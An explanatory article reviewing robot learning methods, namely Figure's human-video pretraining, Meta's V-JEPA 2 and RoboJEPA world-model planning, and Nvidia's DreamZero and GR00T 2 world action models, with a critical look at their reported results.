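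In September, people were uploading about 35 minutes of video to Index every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Index would take about 48 years to reach 100,000 years of video. The hundredfold expansion that Figure plans would cut this to about six months. But that much video would not close Goldberg's gap, because an hour of someone folding laundry may repeat much of the previous hour, and the video doesn't include robot motor commands.

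Dyna Robotics, another robot company, claims more than a million hours of human video for its model DYNA-2. Uploads to Index exceed that number in about 20 days, but this is before filtering, and Figure does not say what share it keeps. Each company counted its own hours. Neither count measures skill, so the 30-home comparison is much better evidence for Index than the amount of video is.

### From a person's hand to a robot's

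Researchers first used human video mainly to train the part of a robot's network that processes images. Human video doesn't include robot commands, so to teach a robot movement from it, researchers need a substitute, usually the path of the person's hand.

Suppose someone films their own kitchen with a camera on their head. Software estimates the position and orientation of the wrist relative to the camera in frame t; call this Pₜ. It also estimates where the camera is in the room, Cₜ, because the head moves too. Written as matrices, the two combine to give the hand's place in the room, Hₜ = CₜPₜ. The movement over the next k frames is then

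Δ = Hₜ⁻¹ Hₜ₊ₖ

The inverse, Hₜ⁻¹, expresses the movement relative to the hand's starting point. Reaching 20 centimetres forward therefore gives the same Δ in any kitchen, and a network can learn to predict Δ from the image much as a VLA learns to predict an action chunk. Retargeting then converts the movement into joint angles for a body with different proportions. This is the general method. Figure describes the Index pipeline only as far as the captions and does not explain how it gets from video to action.

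A video of someone lifting a mug shows where the fingers went but hardly how tightly they squeezed, and it contains no touch data for training a robot to use its fingertip sensors. The robot has to learn about force and touch from robot data or from practice. Walking requires less of this knowledge, which may be why Figure's robots learned it from human video first. Figure reported in *Project Go-Big* that its robots could find their way through cluttered rooms after training only on first-person human video.

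Other developers try to use training data that is closer to the robot's own movements. *RDT2*, for example, was trained on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device. Nvidia's GR00T 2 also learns partly from human data.

Findings differ somewhat on what makes human video useful. Physical Intelligence found that it began to help as a model's earlier robot training became more varied. The model represented human and robot recordings separately without that training, but the representations overlapped more as the training increased, and greater overlap accompanied better performance on unfamiliar tests. Helix 2.5 learns in the opposite order, first from human video and then from its task data. Figure's result suggests that enough human video can help without varied robot training beforehand, although the two companies used different robots and tests.

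It is also unclear which part of Index caused the improvement. Figure says that none of the three chores accounts for more than 1.90% of Index, and offers this as evidence that the model learned general skills. But 1.90% of a million hours would be 19,000 hours, almost twice the length of the company recordings that trained π0. Removing every video of towels, toys and beds from Index and repeating the test would show how much of the improvement comes from watching people do the same chores.

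### What the scaling relation measures

Figure also reports a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of training data and a model's performance. Its researchers pretrained four models of the same size on one, two, four and eight equal portions of Index, each set containing the one before. They then trained all four on the same robot tasks and measured each model's error in predicting the next action in recordings it had not seen.

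The error fell smoothly with each doubling. The researchers used the first three models to predict the fourth model's error before training it, and missed by 0.54% of the total improvement between the smallest and largest sets. The forecast is impressive, but it is a single one, over three doublings.

The error is also only an indirect measure of success at housework. A lower error means that the model's next movement is closer to the recorded one. Over a long task, that can make a large difference, as with the toys, or none at all if failures come from rare situations that barely affect the average, such as a duvet caught under the mattress. Figure gives success rates only for models with and without Index, so the curve can't yet show how much video would raise success from 56% to 90%. Like π0's training loss, the error covers only the robot's own movement, not its effect on the towel.

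### Retries

The robots sometimes correct their mistakes. In one video described by 智东西, a robot misses the last toy, changes its angle and tries again without help. Others step back to find a better stance or walk round the bed to reach the far corner. Figure considers these recoveries one of the main benefits of learning from people.

That may be right, since people who film their chores fumble too. But the evidence consists of examples, and a success rate mixes the robot's skill on the first attempt with its ability to recover. The time limits allow several attempts, so the estimated 94% per toy already includes retries. Counting first misses and later recoveries in both versions of the model would separate the two abilities. It would not show whether Helix 2.5 predicts that a grasp will fail, because a VLA can retry without predicting anything.

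### Does 56% mean it fails to generalise?

Two people in the industry criticised the result within days, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and the robots had failed in 183 trials. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, holds that a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so he takes the figures as proof that imitation learning cannot generalise.

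Zhao's point is hard to dispute, particularly in a home with glassware and small children. Sunday's own model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The article rightly warns against a direct comparison, because each Sunday trial involved one garment, while each Figure trial involved four towels. Still, a robot with Sunday's success rate would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, well above Figure's 62%. The difference in counting therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest could come from the robots, the fabrics or the surroundings.

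Ensslen's definition doesn't separate poor generalisation from unreliability. A robot that made 56% of beds in new homes but 95% in the homes where it trained would have trouble generalising, while one that made 56% in both would generalise well but be unreliable everywhere. Researchers can distinguish the two problems by testing the same policy in familiar homes, or by training a control on data from the test homes, as Physical Intelligence did for π0.5. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 suggests the problem is unreliability, because a policy trained on data from its own workplace did about as well. But the two models also differ in their pretraining and in the amount of task data, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

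### What an outside test would need

Figure's comparison between two versions of its own model looks sound because the architecture, task data and test conditions were the same. The large gap is therefore good evidence that Index helps. The 56% success rate depends much more on Figure's choice of the homes, the three chores and the objects. The writer at 极客公园 thought the homes in the videos still looked like thirty well-lit show flats, and 爱范儿 notes that rented houses may lack Lego on the carpet or a charging cable in the sofa. Figure's statement that the robots succeeded at least once in every home adds little, because at least one success is expected from 14 trials per home at that rate.

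Outside testers would need access to the robots and the fixed policies, and would have to choose the homes themselves, preferably with people still living in them. They would buy the objects, decide on the number of trials in advance and have the results judged by people who don't know which version they are watching. Some chores should be ones that Figure has not trained for, since the present test includes none.

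They would also want a recording of every trial. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, posted four hours of video from the homes, far more than companies usually release. But one successful towel trial took more than five minutes, and 87 trials of that length would last over seven hours, so the published video is probably a selection. An outsider could learn most about what the robots notice from the 183 failures.

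## V-JEPA 2: choosing actions by predicting their results

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Before every movement, it uses a world model and a picture of the goal to compare the likely results of several possible movements. The π models and Helix 2.5 don't make this comparison.

Engineers call this method model-predictive control. The agent plans ahead, carries out only the first step, then looks again and makes a new plan. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a version that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in 2022. In his version, a separate cost module rates each predicted future. An agent that plans with a world model can in principle pursue goals that nobody has demonstrated, unlike a policy that copies demonstrations.

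### Training on video, then on a robot

The first stage of training involves no robot. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with a billion parameters on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder turns video into a representation, which here is a grid of numbers describing each part of the scene. The researchers hid patches of each clip and trained a second network, the predictor, to work out the representation of the hidden patches from the visible ones. The loss is

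‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks where the missing patches were. The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every video the same representation. To prevent that, the target comes from Ē, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder. Training does not adjust Ē directly.

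The model still hasn't learned what a robot's commands do. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection of recordings of a Franka robot arm steered by people. Each action in this data is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between one frame and the next, a quarter of a second later. The predictor takes the current representation and an action, and outputs the representation of the next frame. They call the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

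The 23,000 recordings included failures, and none were labeled with the task or whether it succeeded. A policy that copies its data would learn to repeat the failed grasps, but a world model can learn from them what happens when the robot's fingers close in the wrong place.

### Planning one movement

Suppose the goal is a photograph of the gripper holding a cup. Each decision goes through these steps:

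1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into representations, z and z_g.
2. The planner draws 800 random action sequences from a bell curve centred on no movement.
3. The predictor calculates the representation that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted result and the goal.
5. It keeps the best few, shifts and narrows the bell curve to fit them, and draws again. After ten rounds, it settles on the centre of the curve.
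6. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and starts again.

The planner is looking for the sequence with the smallest value of

ℰ(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

where s is the current state of the gripper and T is the number of steps it looks ahead. In a speed test with T = 1, each movement required 8,000 predictions, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

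The predictions don't have to be very accurate for this to work. In one example the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, and the action with the lowest score was about 5 centimetres in the same direction. The robot would stop halfway, take another image and move again, so the error would slow it down but not make it fail the task.

### Results in two new laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. The model had been trained on this type of arm, but the rooms and objects were new to it. They compared it with Octo, an openly released VLA they had trained further on Droid. Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory.

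| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials, the margin of error on most of these figures is about 20 percentage points either way. The lead over Octo is larger than that in most cases. Oddly, the table shows that the robot placed the box more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test.

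The robot also had more help in the pick-and-place test, where a person supplied three goal images: the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It needed the intermediate images because moving towards the cup first may take it further from the final picture, and a planner that looks only one step ahead and minimises the distance to that picture will not make the detour. A person therefore set the order of the stages, and V-JEPA 2-AC chose the movements within each stage by their predicted results.

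The planner switched to the second goal image after four movements and to the third after ten more, whether or not the gripper was holding anything. It received a new camera image after every movement but did not use it to check whether a stage had succeeded. Calculating all 18 movements at 16 seconds each would take nearly five minutes.

The model was also sensitive to camera placement. It has to infer from the image which direction is forward for the arm, but the arm's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked in all their experiments.

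### RoboJEPA

*RoboJEPA*, by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta, presents the direct successor to V-JEPA 2 and was published on 8 October 2026. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, with the robots' actions included. This was over a hundred times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They also switched to a newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, because larger predictors were not reliably better with the old one.

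RoboJEPA is given a single image of the finished task as its goal. On the real arm, it plans five steps ahead, considers 4,096 candidate plans in each round, and carries out two actions before planning again. With the largest model, each plan takes several seconds on a GPU cluster.

| Success rate on a real arm | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
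| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

(Zholus and colleagues give 30 trials per task for RoboJEPA, but 2% is impossible with 30, so some tests must have had more.)

The comparison with π0.5 is rough, since π0.5 received written instructions and had extra training on Droid. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because Droid mostly shows objects being picked up and put somewhere, and rarely uses the word "lift". RoboJEPA avoids that problem because its goal is a picture. On pick-and-place, however, it did much worse than π0.5 and scored well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% to 80%. The tests differ, but performance should drop when nobody supplies the intermediate images. Hierarchical planning might help by using a coarse prediction to set intermediate goals for a finer one. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites two attempts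 at this from 2026, including H-JEPA.

Model size also affected how the robot behaved. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident after a grasp and dropped the object. Small models rarely recovered from a bad approach, while larger ones could adjust and try again.

A simulated pushing task gives the clearest evidence about whether the model can predict the consequences of its actions. The robot arm starts in the same position it has in the goal image, and only a bag of flour has moved. To match the image, the arm has to leave its position, push the bag and come back, so the model has to predict that contact will move the bag. No model trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded, even though success only required moving the bag towards its target. Models learned to move the arm through free space with about a hundredth of that training,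 so predicting where the arm will go is evidently much easier than predicting what it will do to an object.

### Pixels or representations

A video world model predicts the image itself. Assran and colleagues tested one, Nvidia's Cosmos, with the same planning method after training it further on Droid. It took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task in 20 trials, though it reached a target position 80% of the time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, says V-JEPA 2-AC was about 15 times faster. But V-JEPA 2-AC also tested ten times as many candidates for each action, so it was about 150 times faster per prediction. Much of that difference may come from the size of Cosmos, which had 7 billion parameters. Because the models also differed in how many candidates they tested, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predicting video.

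The argument for predicting representations rather than pixels is that much of an image is both unpredictable and irrelevant. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field of grass, where a model that predicts pixels has to predict every blade, while a representation can leave them out. This leaves the model with less to predict, even if the representation is larger than the image. V-JEPA 2-AC uses 360,448 numbers for an image that contains 196,608 colour values. The review also cites a study which found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes its internal features informative about actions.

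However, a representation can also leave out something the robot needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness", where the encoder gives different scenes different representations but omits physical quantities that planning depends on. Adding those quantities to the training improved planning. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tied the representation to the robot's physical position and motion. Planning improved on all four simulated tasks, with success rates of 87% to 100% on three of them. A pixel model has less opportunity to drop such information because its training penalises anything missing from the picture.

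Predicted video is also easier for people to check than predicted representations. To see what RoboJEPA predicts, Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate network that turns representations into pictures. That network generates three of every four frames itself, so it adds some of the detail in the pictures.

Another weakness is that the formula for distance to the goal gives every feature the same weight, so a changed shadow can count against an action as much as a misplaced cup. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers write this formula by hand after training. It proposes S-JEPA as a replacement, which scores plans with the training objective itself and can also take a written instruction.

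### How learned predictions fail

To look several steps ahead, a world model has to use its own predictions as input, so errors build up. Suppose each prediction adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After T steps, the total is

ε × (Lᵀ − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 1 centimetre and L = 1.2, the error is about 7 centimetres after five steps and 26 after ten. RoboJEPA's developers reduced this problem by training models to predict more steps from their own output in the last part of training. When models were trained on only two steps, larger ones were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. After training on ten steps, success rose steadily with the amount of training.

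Searching for the best action creates a different problem, because the planner may exploit inaccurate predictions. Suppose 800 actions are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The action with the best score will look about 3.2σ better than it is, because the planner has picked the one with the error that most inflates the score. Searching more actions makes the overestimate larger. *Physical AI* warns that a policy may also exploit inaccurate predictions. A policy that practises inside a world model, as in Dreamer 4, can learn to do this.

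One safeguard is to let a trained policy propose a few sensible actions and use the world model only to choose among them. With five proposals, the expected exaggeration falls to about 1.2σ. *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three separately trained predictors built on V-JEPA 2's encoder, and accounted for disagreement between them. Success rose from 76.3% to 78.6% on 50 simulated tasks with π0.5, from 33.9% to 36.8% on a second benchmark with a different policy, and from 77.1% to 77.9% on a third. The gains are small, perhaps because five proposals from one policy are often similar.

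The third kind of failure comes from the training data, which contains many grasps that hold and few that slip, because people who record demonstrations usually succeed. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five video world models on simulated interactions that included many failed grasps, and compared the object's predicted motion with its actual motion. Their baseline was a still copy of the first frame, which amounts to predicting that nothing moves. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

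The models predicted the robot better than the objects it handled. For Nvidia's Cosmos3 Nano, the error for the gripper was 38% below that of the still image, but the error for the object was only 3% below. A planner using such a model could predict where the gripper would go, but little about what would happen to the object. Someone using the model to evaluate a policy would probably overrate the policy.

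Zhao and colleagues then built a data set of 62,000 simulated attempts, about 13,600 of which involved failure, by taking successful grasps and shifting their position, angle or timing. Training on this data, with extra weight on the areas around contact, cut Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects not used in that training. Its error in predicting how the results of two actions would differ fell by 43.3%. This error matters most for choosing between actions. The model's video predictions also became more accurate on recordings of real failures.

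This training only partly fixes the problem. Cosmos3 Nano's object error fell by 37% on clips without failures but only 21% on clips with them, and another model, DreamDojo, became worse at predicting objects after the same training. Zhao and colleagues measured how well the models predicted motion, so their results don't establish that a robot would drop fewer objects.

### Stopping when the futures disagree

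A world model can also help a VLA decide how much of an action chunk to carry out. A long chunk is safe while the arm crosses empty space but risky when the fingers are about to touch something. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, had a policy propose several chunks and used a world model to predict the result of each. At every future step k, they calculated

U_k = D_k / M_k

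D_k measures how much the predicted futures differ, and M_k measures how far they have moved from the present scene. U_k is therefore the share of the predicted change that depends on which chunk the robot chooses. The robot uses the proposed chunk whose predicted future is closest to the average. It carries out that chunk until the point where U_k starts to rise faster, then plans again. If the method finds no such point, the robot carries out the longest stretch allowed.

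On 24 altered LIBERO tasks, the success rate rose from 88.1% to 93.5% for π0.5, from 67.9% to 77.7% for π0, and from 45.8% to 79.0% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. In a simulated kitchen, each policy gained about three percentage points.

Much of the improvement for π0.5 may come simply from using longer chunks. The standard version carried out five actions at a time. When Li and colleagues fixed the number at eight and used no world model, success reached 92.9%. The full method succeeded three more times than that in 480 trials. Choosing the most typical future while keeping the length at five lowered success to 86.3%.

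Predicted futures can also agree when the action fails. If a world model predicts a firm grip after every missed grasp, its predictions will agree perfectly and the robot will carry on. The method sets the length of each chunk before the movement starts, so it cannot react if the cup slips halfway through.

### Does better prediction make better robots?

Within one family of models, it often does. Zholus and colleagues found that RoboJEPA's prediction error falls with training compute C according to

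L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that remains however much compute they add, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the larger ones closely. Models with lower error also planned better in simulation, so developers can use the error to choose between models before testing them on a robot. But the relationship depends on measuring the right error, as the obstacle test showed, and it does not hold for every task. On the real arm, grasping improved with size, while pick-and-place peaked at 2 billion parameters. The models are also close to the limit of what their current data can teach them, so further progress probably needs more varied recordings.

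How realistic a model's video looks is a poorer guide. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LingBot-VA scored 92 for video quality, compared with nearly 100 for the best model, but its predictions of how objects move were less accurate than a still image.

It is harder to say whether a robot does better with a world model than without one, because few tests compare the two. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues examined 160 benchmarks in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026). Of these, 113 run a policy and count completed tasks, 43 score the quality of predictions without acting on them, and only four turn predictions into actions and score the result. Eleven of the 160 explicitly compare a world model with a policy that acts directly, but none of those four does. They conclude that existing benchmarks cannot settle the question.

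They propose running both kinds of system on the same tasks, under the same conditions, and reporting the difference for each ability. The experiments with π0.5 come close to this because they add the world model and leave the policy unchanged. The results suggest that prediction improves an already good policy by a few percentage points, and that simpler changes can sometimes help nearly as much. The comparison is harder for models such as DreamZero, which predict video and actions together, because removing the video prediction also changes the policy.

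## DreamZero and GR00T 2: predicting video and actions together

V-JEPA 2 has to test thousands of candidate movements before it makes one. A world action model (WAM) avoids that search by generating a short video of the task progressing, together with the actions that would produce it. The chip maker Nvidia has built two prominent examples: DreamZero, published in February 2026, and GR00T 2, which it announced on 9 November.

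Nvidia's earlier GR00T models were VLAs, including GR00T N1.7, which the company released in April (Nvidia, 2026). GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reported that chief executive Jensen Huang had already previewed a successor with a different design, based on the DreamZero research.

### Starting from a video model

π0 started from a model trained on images and text. Such a model can recognise a shoelace, but still pictures contain little information about how a lace comes undone. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built DreamZero from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that turns an image into a video. If a model can already generate a plausible video of hands untying a lace, it mainly has to learn what the motion looks like on a robot and which motor commands produce it.

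Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes an experiment that gives an idea of what video models learn without robot training. Google's Veo 3.1 received a single image of a robot arm near a toaster and a prompt for a video of the arm pushing down the lever, then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and the actions were in the right order, but the lever never went all the way down, the arm sometimes seemed to pull it up, and the gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. This was one attempt with one prompt, but it shows why a video model needs further training before it can control a robot.

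### One network, two outputs

DreamZero receives recent camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. On the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, it generates an action chunk of 48 commands, which lasts 1.6 seconds, and a video of the same period. Ye and colleagues write the policy as

π(v, a | h, c, q) = π(v | h, c, q) × π(a | h, v, q)

where h is the images so far, c the instruction, q the joint positions, v the coming video and a the actions. The first factor on the right predicts how the scene should change. The second is called inverse dynamics, and works out which actions would produce that change. Suppose the predicted video shows the gripper moving five centimetres towards a cup. Finding the joint movements for those five centimetres is much easier than finding them from the words "put the cup away".

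DreamZero uses the same flow matching as π0, but trains a single network to turn random noise into a compressed video as well as a chunk of actions. π0's loss covered only the robot's movement, while DreamZero's also penalises the network for getting the cup's movement wrong, so training directly teaches it something about the results of actions.

DreamZero generates one future and the actions to match, rather than predicting what would follow from a proposed action. Because it learned from demonstrations, that future will usually be one in which the task goes well. It therefore predicts a result for the action it is about to take, but doesn't choose between actions by their expected results. V-JEPA 2 does predict what will follow from a proposed action, so it can compare a firm grip with a loose one.

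After each chunk, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real camera images. This stops errors from building up over successive predictions and lets the robot respond if the cup has slipped. But DreamZero discards the predicted frames without comparing them with the real ones, even though a large difference could indicate that something had gone wrong.

### Where the video comes in

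Developers disagree about when a WAM should generate its video. UniPi, an early example from 2023, and the recent LingBot-VA generate the video first and then derive the actions from it. This lets a person inspect the video before the robot moves, but the robot has to wait for the video, and any mistake in it can cause a mistake in the movement.

DreamZero and GR00T 2 generate video and actions jointly. So does Cosmos Policy, which also estimates how valuable the predicted state is.

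*Fast-WAM* and similar models learn to predict video during training but generate only actions when the robot runs. *iWAM* (2026) uses the video model at run time without producing a video. It runs the model once, starting from random noise, and passes the model's internal activity to a policy that generates the actions. During training, *iWAM* starts instead from noise calculated from the demonstrated video, so that the activity contains information about what actually happened next.

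### From 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds

On a single graphics chip, the basic version of DreamZero took about 5.7 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have stood still most of the time. Ye and colleagues first let the robot carry out one chunk of movement while the network calculated the next, as π0.7 does. For smooth movement, each calculation then had to take less than about 200 milliseconds.

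Most of the time went on passing data through a very large network 16 times, so leaving out the video would not have helped much. The engineers split the work between two chips. They also reused earlier results when the network's output hardly changed between steps, which cut the 16 steps to about four. More efficient code and less precise arithmetic brought the time down to about 350 milliseconds.

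Going from four steps to one saved another 200 milliseconds, but the robot's progress score on a table-clearing task fell from 83% to 52%, because the network was generating actions alongside a video that was still mostly noise. A variant called DreamZero-Flash was trained for this situation by making the video much noisier than the actions. It scored 74% with one step. Each score comes from ten trials, with standard errors of 6 to 10 percentage points, so the nine-point difference from the four-step score could be chance.

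The final system generates about seven chunks a second on two GB200s, expensive data-centre chips. According to Ye and colleagues, current VLAs can exceed 20 a second on consumer graphics cards.

### DreamZero against VLAs

Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of demonstrations with the AgiBot in 22 places, including homes, supermarkets and offices. They avoided repetition. A typical recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks.

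They then trained two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings, with the same batch size and number of training steps. They trained two versions of each VLA, one starting from a vision-language model with no robot training and the other from the released policy, which had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. The researchers tested every model in new places with new objects, on ten tasks that were in the training data and ten that weren't, such as untying shoelaces and ironing. Each model had 80 trials on each set of ten. They also ran a smaller test on a Franka arm, using models trained on the public Droid recordings.

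| Average progress score | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% | near 0% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | under 1% |
| Franka, new tasks | 49% | 33% | not reported |

The VLAs' scores on new tasks may overstate their ability, because these models often earned partial credit by reaching for an object and trying to grasp it, whatever the instruction was. Success rates on the Franka arm were much lower than the progress scores: 22.5% for DreamZero (9 of 40 trials), 12.5% for GR00T N1.6 (5 of 40) and 7.5% for π0.5 (3 of 40). These counts are too small to establish a difference, so the evidence for DreamZero's lead is mainly its partial progress.

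The tasks counted as new also vary in difficulty. Ye and colleagues define a task by its motion and type of object, so folding socks is new to a model that has only folded shirts. Ironing would also be new, but would probably require the model to learn more than folding socks would.

DreamZero was trained on no more robot data than the VLAs, but its starting model had learned from a vast amount of video, while theirs had learned mostly from still images and text. The comparison is good evidence for starting from a video model, but it doesn't show how much it helps to predict video while the robot works.

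Size doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a shorter training run, DreamZero scored 50% on easy pick-and-place tasks, while VLAs of 5 and 14 billion parameters both scored zero. Since the tasks were so simple, the training method may not have suited the VLAs. Ye and colleagues attribute the result to VLAs needing more repetition. DreamZero benefited from variety, and scored only 33% when they trained it on 500 hours of repetitive demonstrations instead.

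### Learning from other bodies

Video prediction also gives a WAM a simple way to learn from videos of people and other robots. Human video doesn't include motor commands, so Figure's engineers needed a substitute for them. A WAM can instead train on the video alone and learn the commands from its own robot's recordings.

To test this, Ye and colleagues recorded people doing nine of the ten new tasks, for 12 minutes in total, and YAM, a different two-armed robot, doing the same nine for 20 minutes. They then trained DreamZero further on this video mixed with the AgiBot's own data. Its progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with human video and 55.4% with robot video. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so both gains are uncertain. The tasks were also no longer entirely new to the model, because it had trained on video of them, though not of the AgiBot doing them.

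In a second experiment, the researchers transferred DreamZero to YAM using 55 recordings, about half an hour in total. They report that it could still follow instructions and pick up objects that weren't in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The transfer was probably easier because both robots have two arms with similar grippers. A robot with many-jointed fingers may need much more data to learn which commands produce which motion.

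### GR00T 2

GR00T 2 applies the same idea to far more data. Its data include 402,730 hours of first-person human video, 10,184 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of people steering robots (Antipov, 2026, *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает за тебя*). In one experiment, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia increased the amount of human video (易, 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*).

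Nvidia's main test used 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. Its announcement, Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), says that GR00T 2 completed 40 of them at least once without task-specific demonstrations. That number means little without the number of attempts. If a robot has a chance p of completing a task, its chance of doing so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten attempts per task, a robot that succeeds 15% of the time should complete about 80% of the tasks at least once. With twenty attempts, a success rate of 8% is enough to complete about the same share.

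Docca, 易 and Antipov do not give the number of attempts, but 易 and Antipov give the average success rate without demonstrations, which was 40%. If ten tasks had no successes, the robot must have averaged about 50% on the other forty. That is still a substantial result for tasks new to the robot, but "40 of 50" could easily be misread as an 80% success rate.

The average rose to 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and the extra training took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. A gain this large over 50 tasks is unlikely to be chance. For a factory, it may matter more than the result without demonstrations, because three minutes of recording is little work. But the announcement doesn't specify how far the test scenes differed from the demonstrations, so we can't tell from the 95% how well the robot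 copes when the task changes again.

Nvidia ran these tests itself, along with others on more delicate work:

- A robot with two five-fingered hands placed filter paper in a funnel and wetted it in 65% of trials. For this task it had learned only from human demonstrations, though it still needed general data on its own movements.
- A YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of trials after demonstrations with a hand-held gripper.
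- Robot hands with 22 degrees of freedom each installed computer memory modules in 85% of trials.
- After reinforcement learning, success on three precise assembly tasks reached 88% to 96%.

GR00T 2 Turbo, a version with 2 billion parameters, runs on a computer inside the Unitree G1 humanoid. It takes 124 milliseconds per prediction, slightly less than DreamZero needed on two data-centre chips. The humanoid handed out popcorn successfully in all 48 trials, although a robot that fails 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

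Outsiders should soon be able to check more of these results, because Nvidia planned to release the model's weights and code in December. Docca also reports that GR00T 2 ranks in the top three among VLAs and WAMs on four benchmarks, including RoboDojo.

### Does the video cause the better actions?

Ye and colleagues found that the robot closely followed DreamZero's generated video, even when the video showed a mistake. They attribute most failures to bad predictions of the scene rather than to choosing the wrong actions for a good prediction. The results for different model sizes fit this explanation, since the version with 5 billion parameters generated more unrealistic scenes and scored 21%, compared with 50% for the larger version.

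However, the video and the actions could match because both come from the same internal processing, without either controlling the other. The network receives the instruction while it generates both, so the instruction can affect the actions directly, although the formula for the policy suggests that it affects them only through the video. The clearest test would be to replace the predicted video with one of a different movement and see whether the arm makes that movement.

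DreamZero-Flash provides some indirect evidence. When it generates a chunk in one step, it calculates the actions while the video is still noise, so the actions have no finished picture to follow. The robot still keeps most of its performance.

*Fast-WAM* (2026) tested the question more directly by removing one part at a time. A version that learned to predict video but skipped the prediction at run time remained competitive with versions that generated future video first. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. This suggests that learning to predict video helps a WAM mainly by improving its internal representation of the scene.

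*GlanceWAM* (2026) found a larger benefit from generating images of the future at run time. Within a single architecture, this improved results by 7.8% on simulated kitchen tasks. The system generates the images only occasionally and separately from the control loop, so the robot doesn't have to wait for them.

The two results are compatible if explicit predictions help more in some situations than others. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) calls the need for them "still contested", but cites another study in which they made robots more robust to changes in their surroundings. The network may already have enough information to act in a familiar kitchen, but in an altered one, a picture of the intended result may keep it from repeating an old movement. Similarly, Physical Intelligence found that π0.7's subgoal images helped most when the instruction conflicted with the robot's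 usual behaviour. For now, the evidence that video prediction improves training is stronger than the evidence that a robot needs to generate video as it works.

### The case for VLAs

VLAs did much better once Ye and colleagues gave them demonstrations of the particular job. With 33 hours of demonstrations for shirt folding and 40 hours for table clearing, the best VLAs performed about as well as DreamZero on those two tasks, even in new places. DreamZero kept a clear lead only on packing fruit, which had 12 hours of demonstrations. A company that wants a robot for one known task may therefore gain little from a WAM, and would need more computing power to run one of DreamZero's size.

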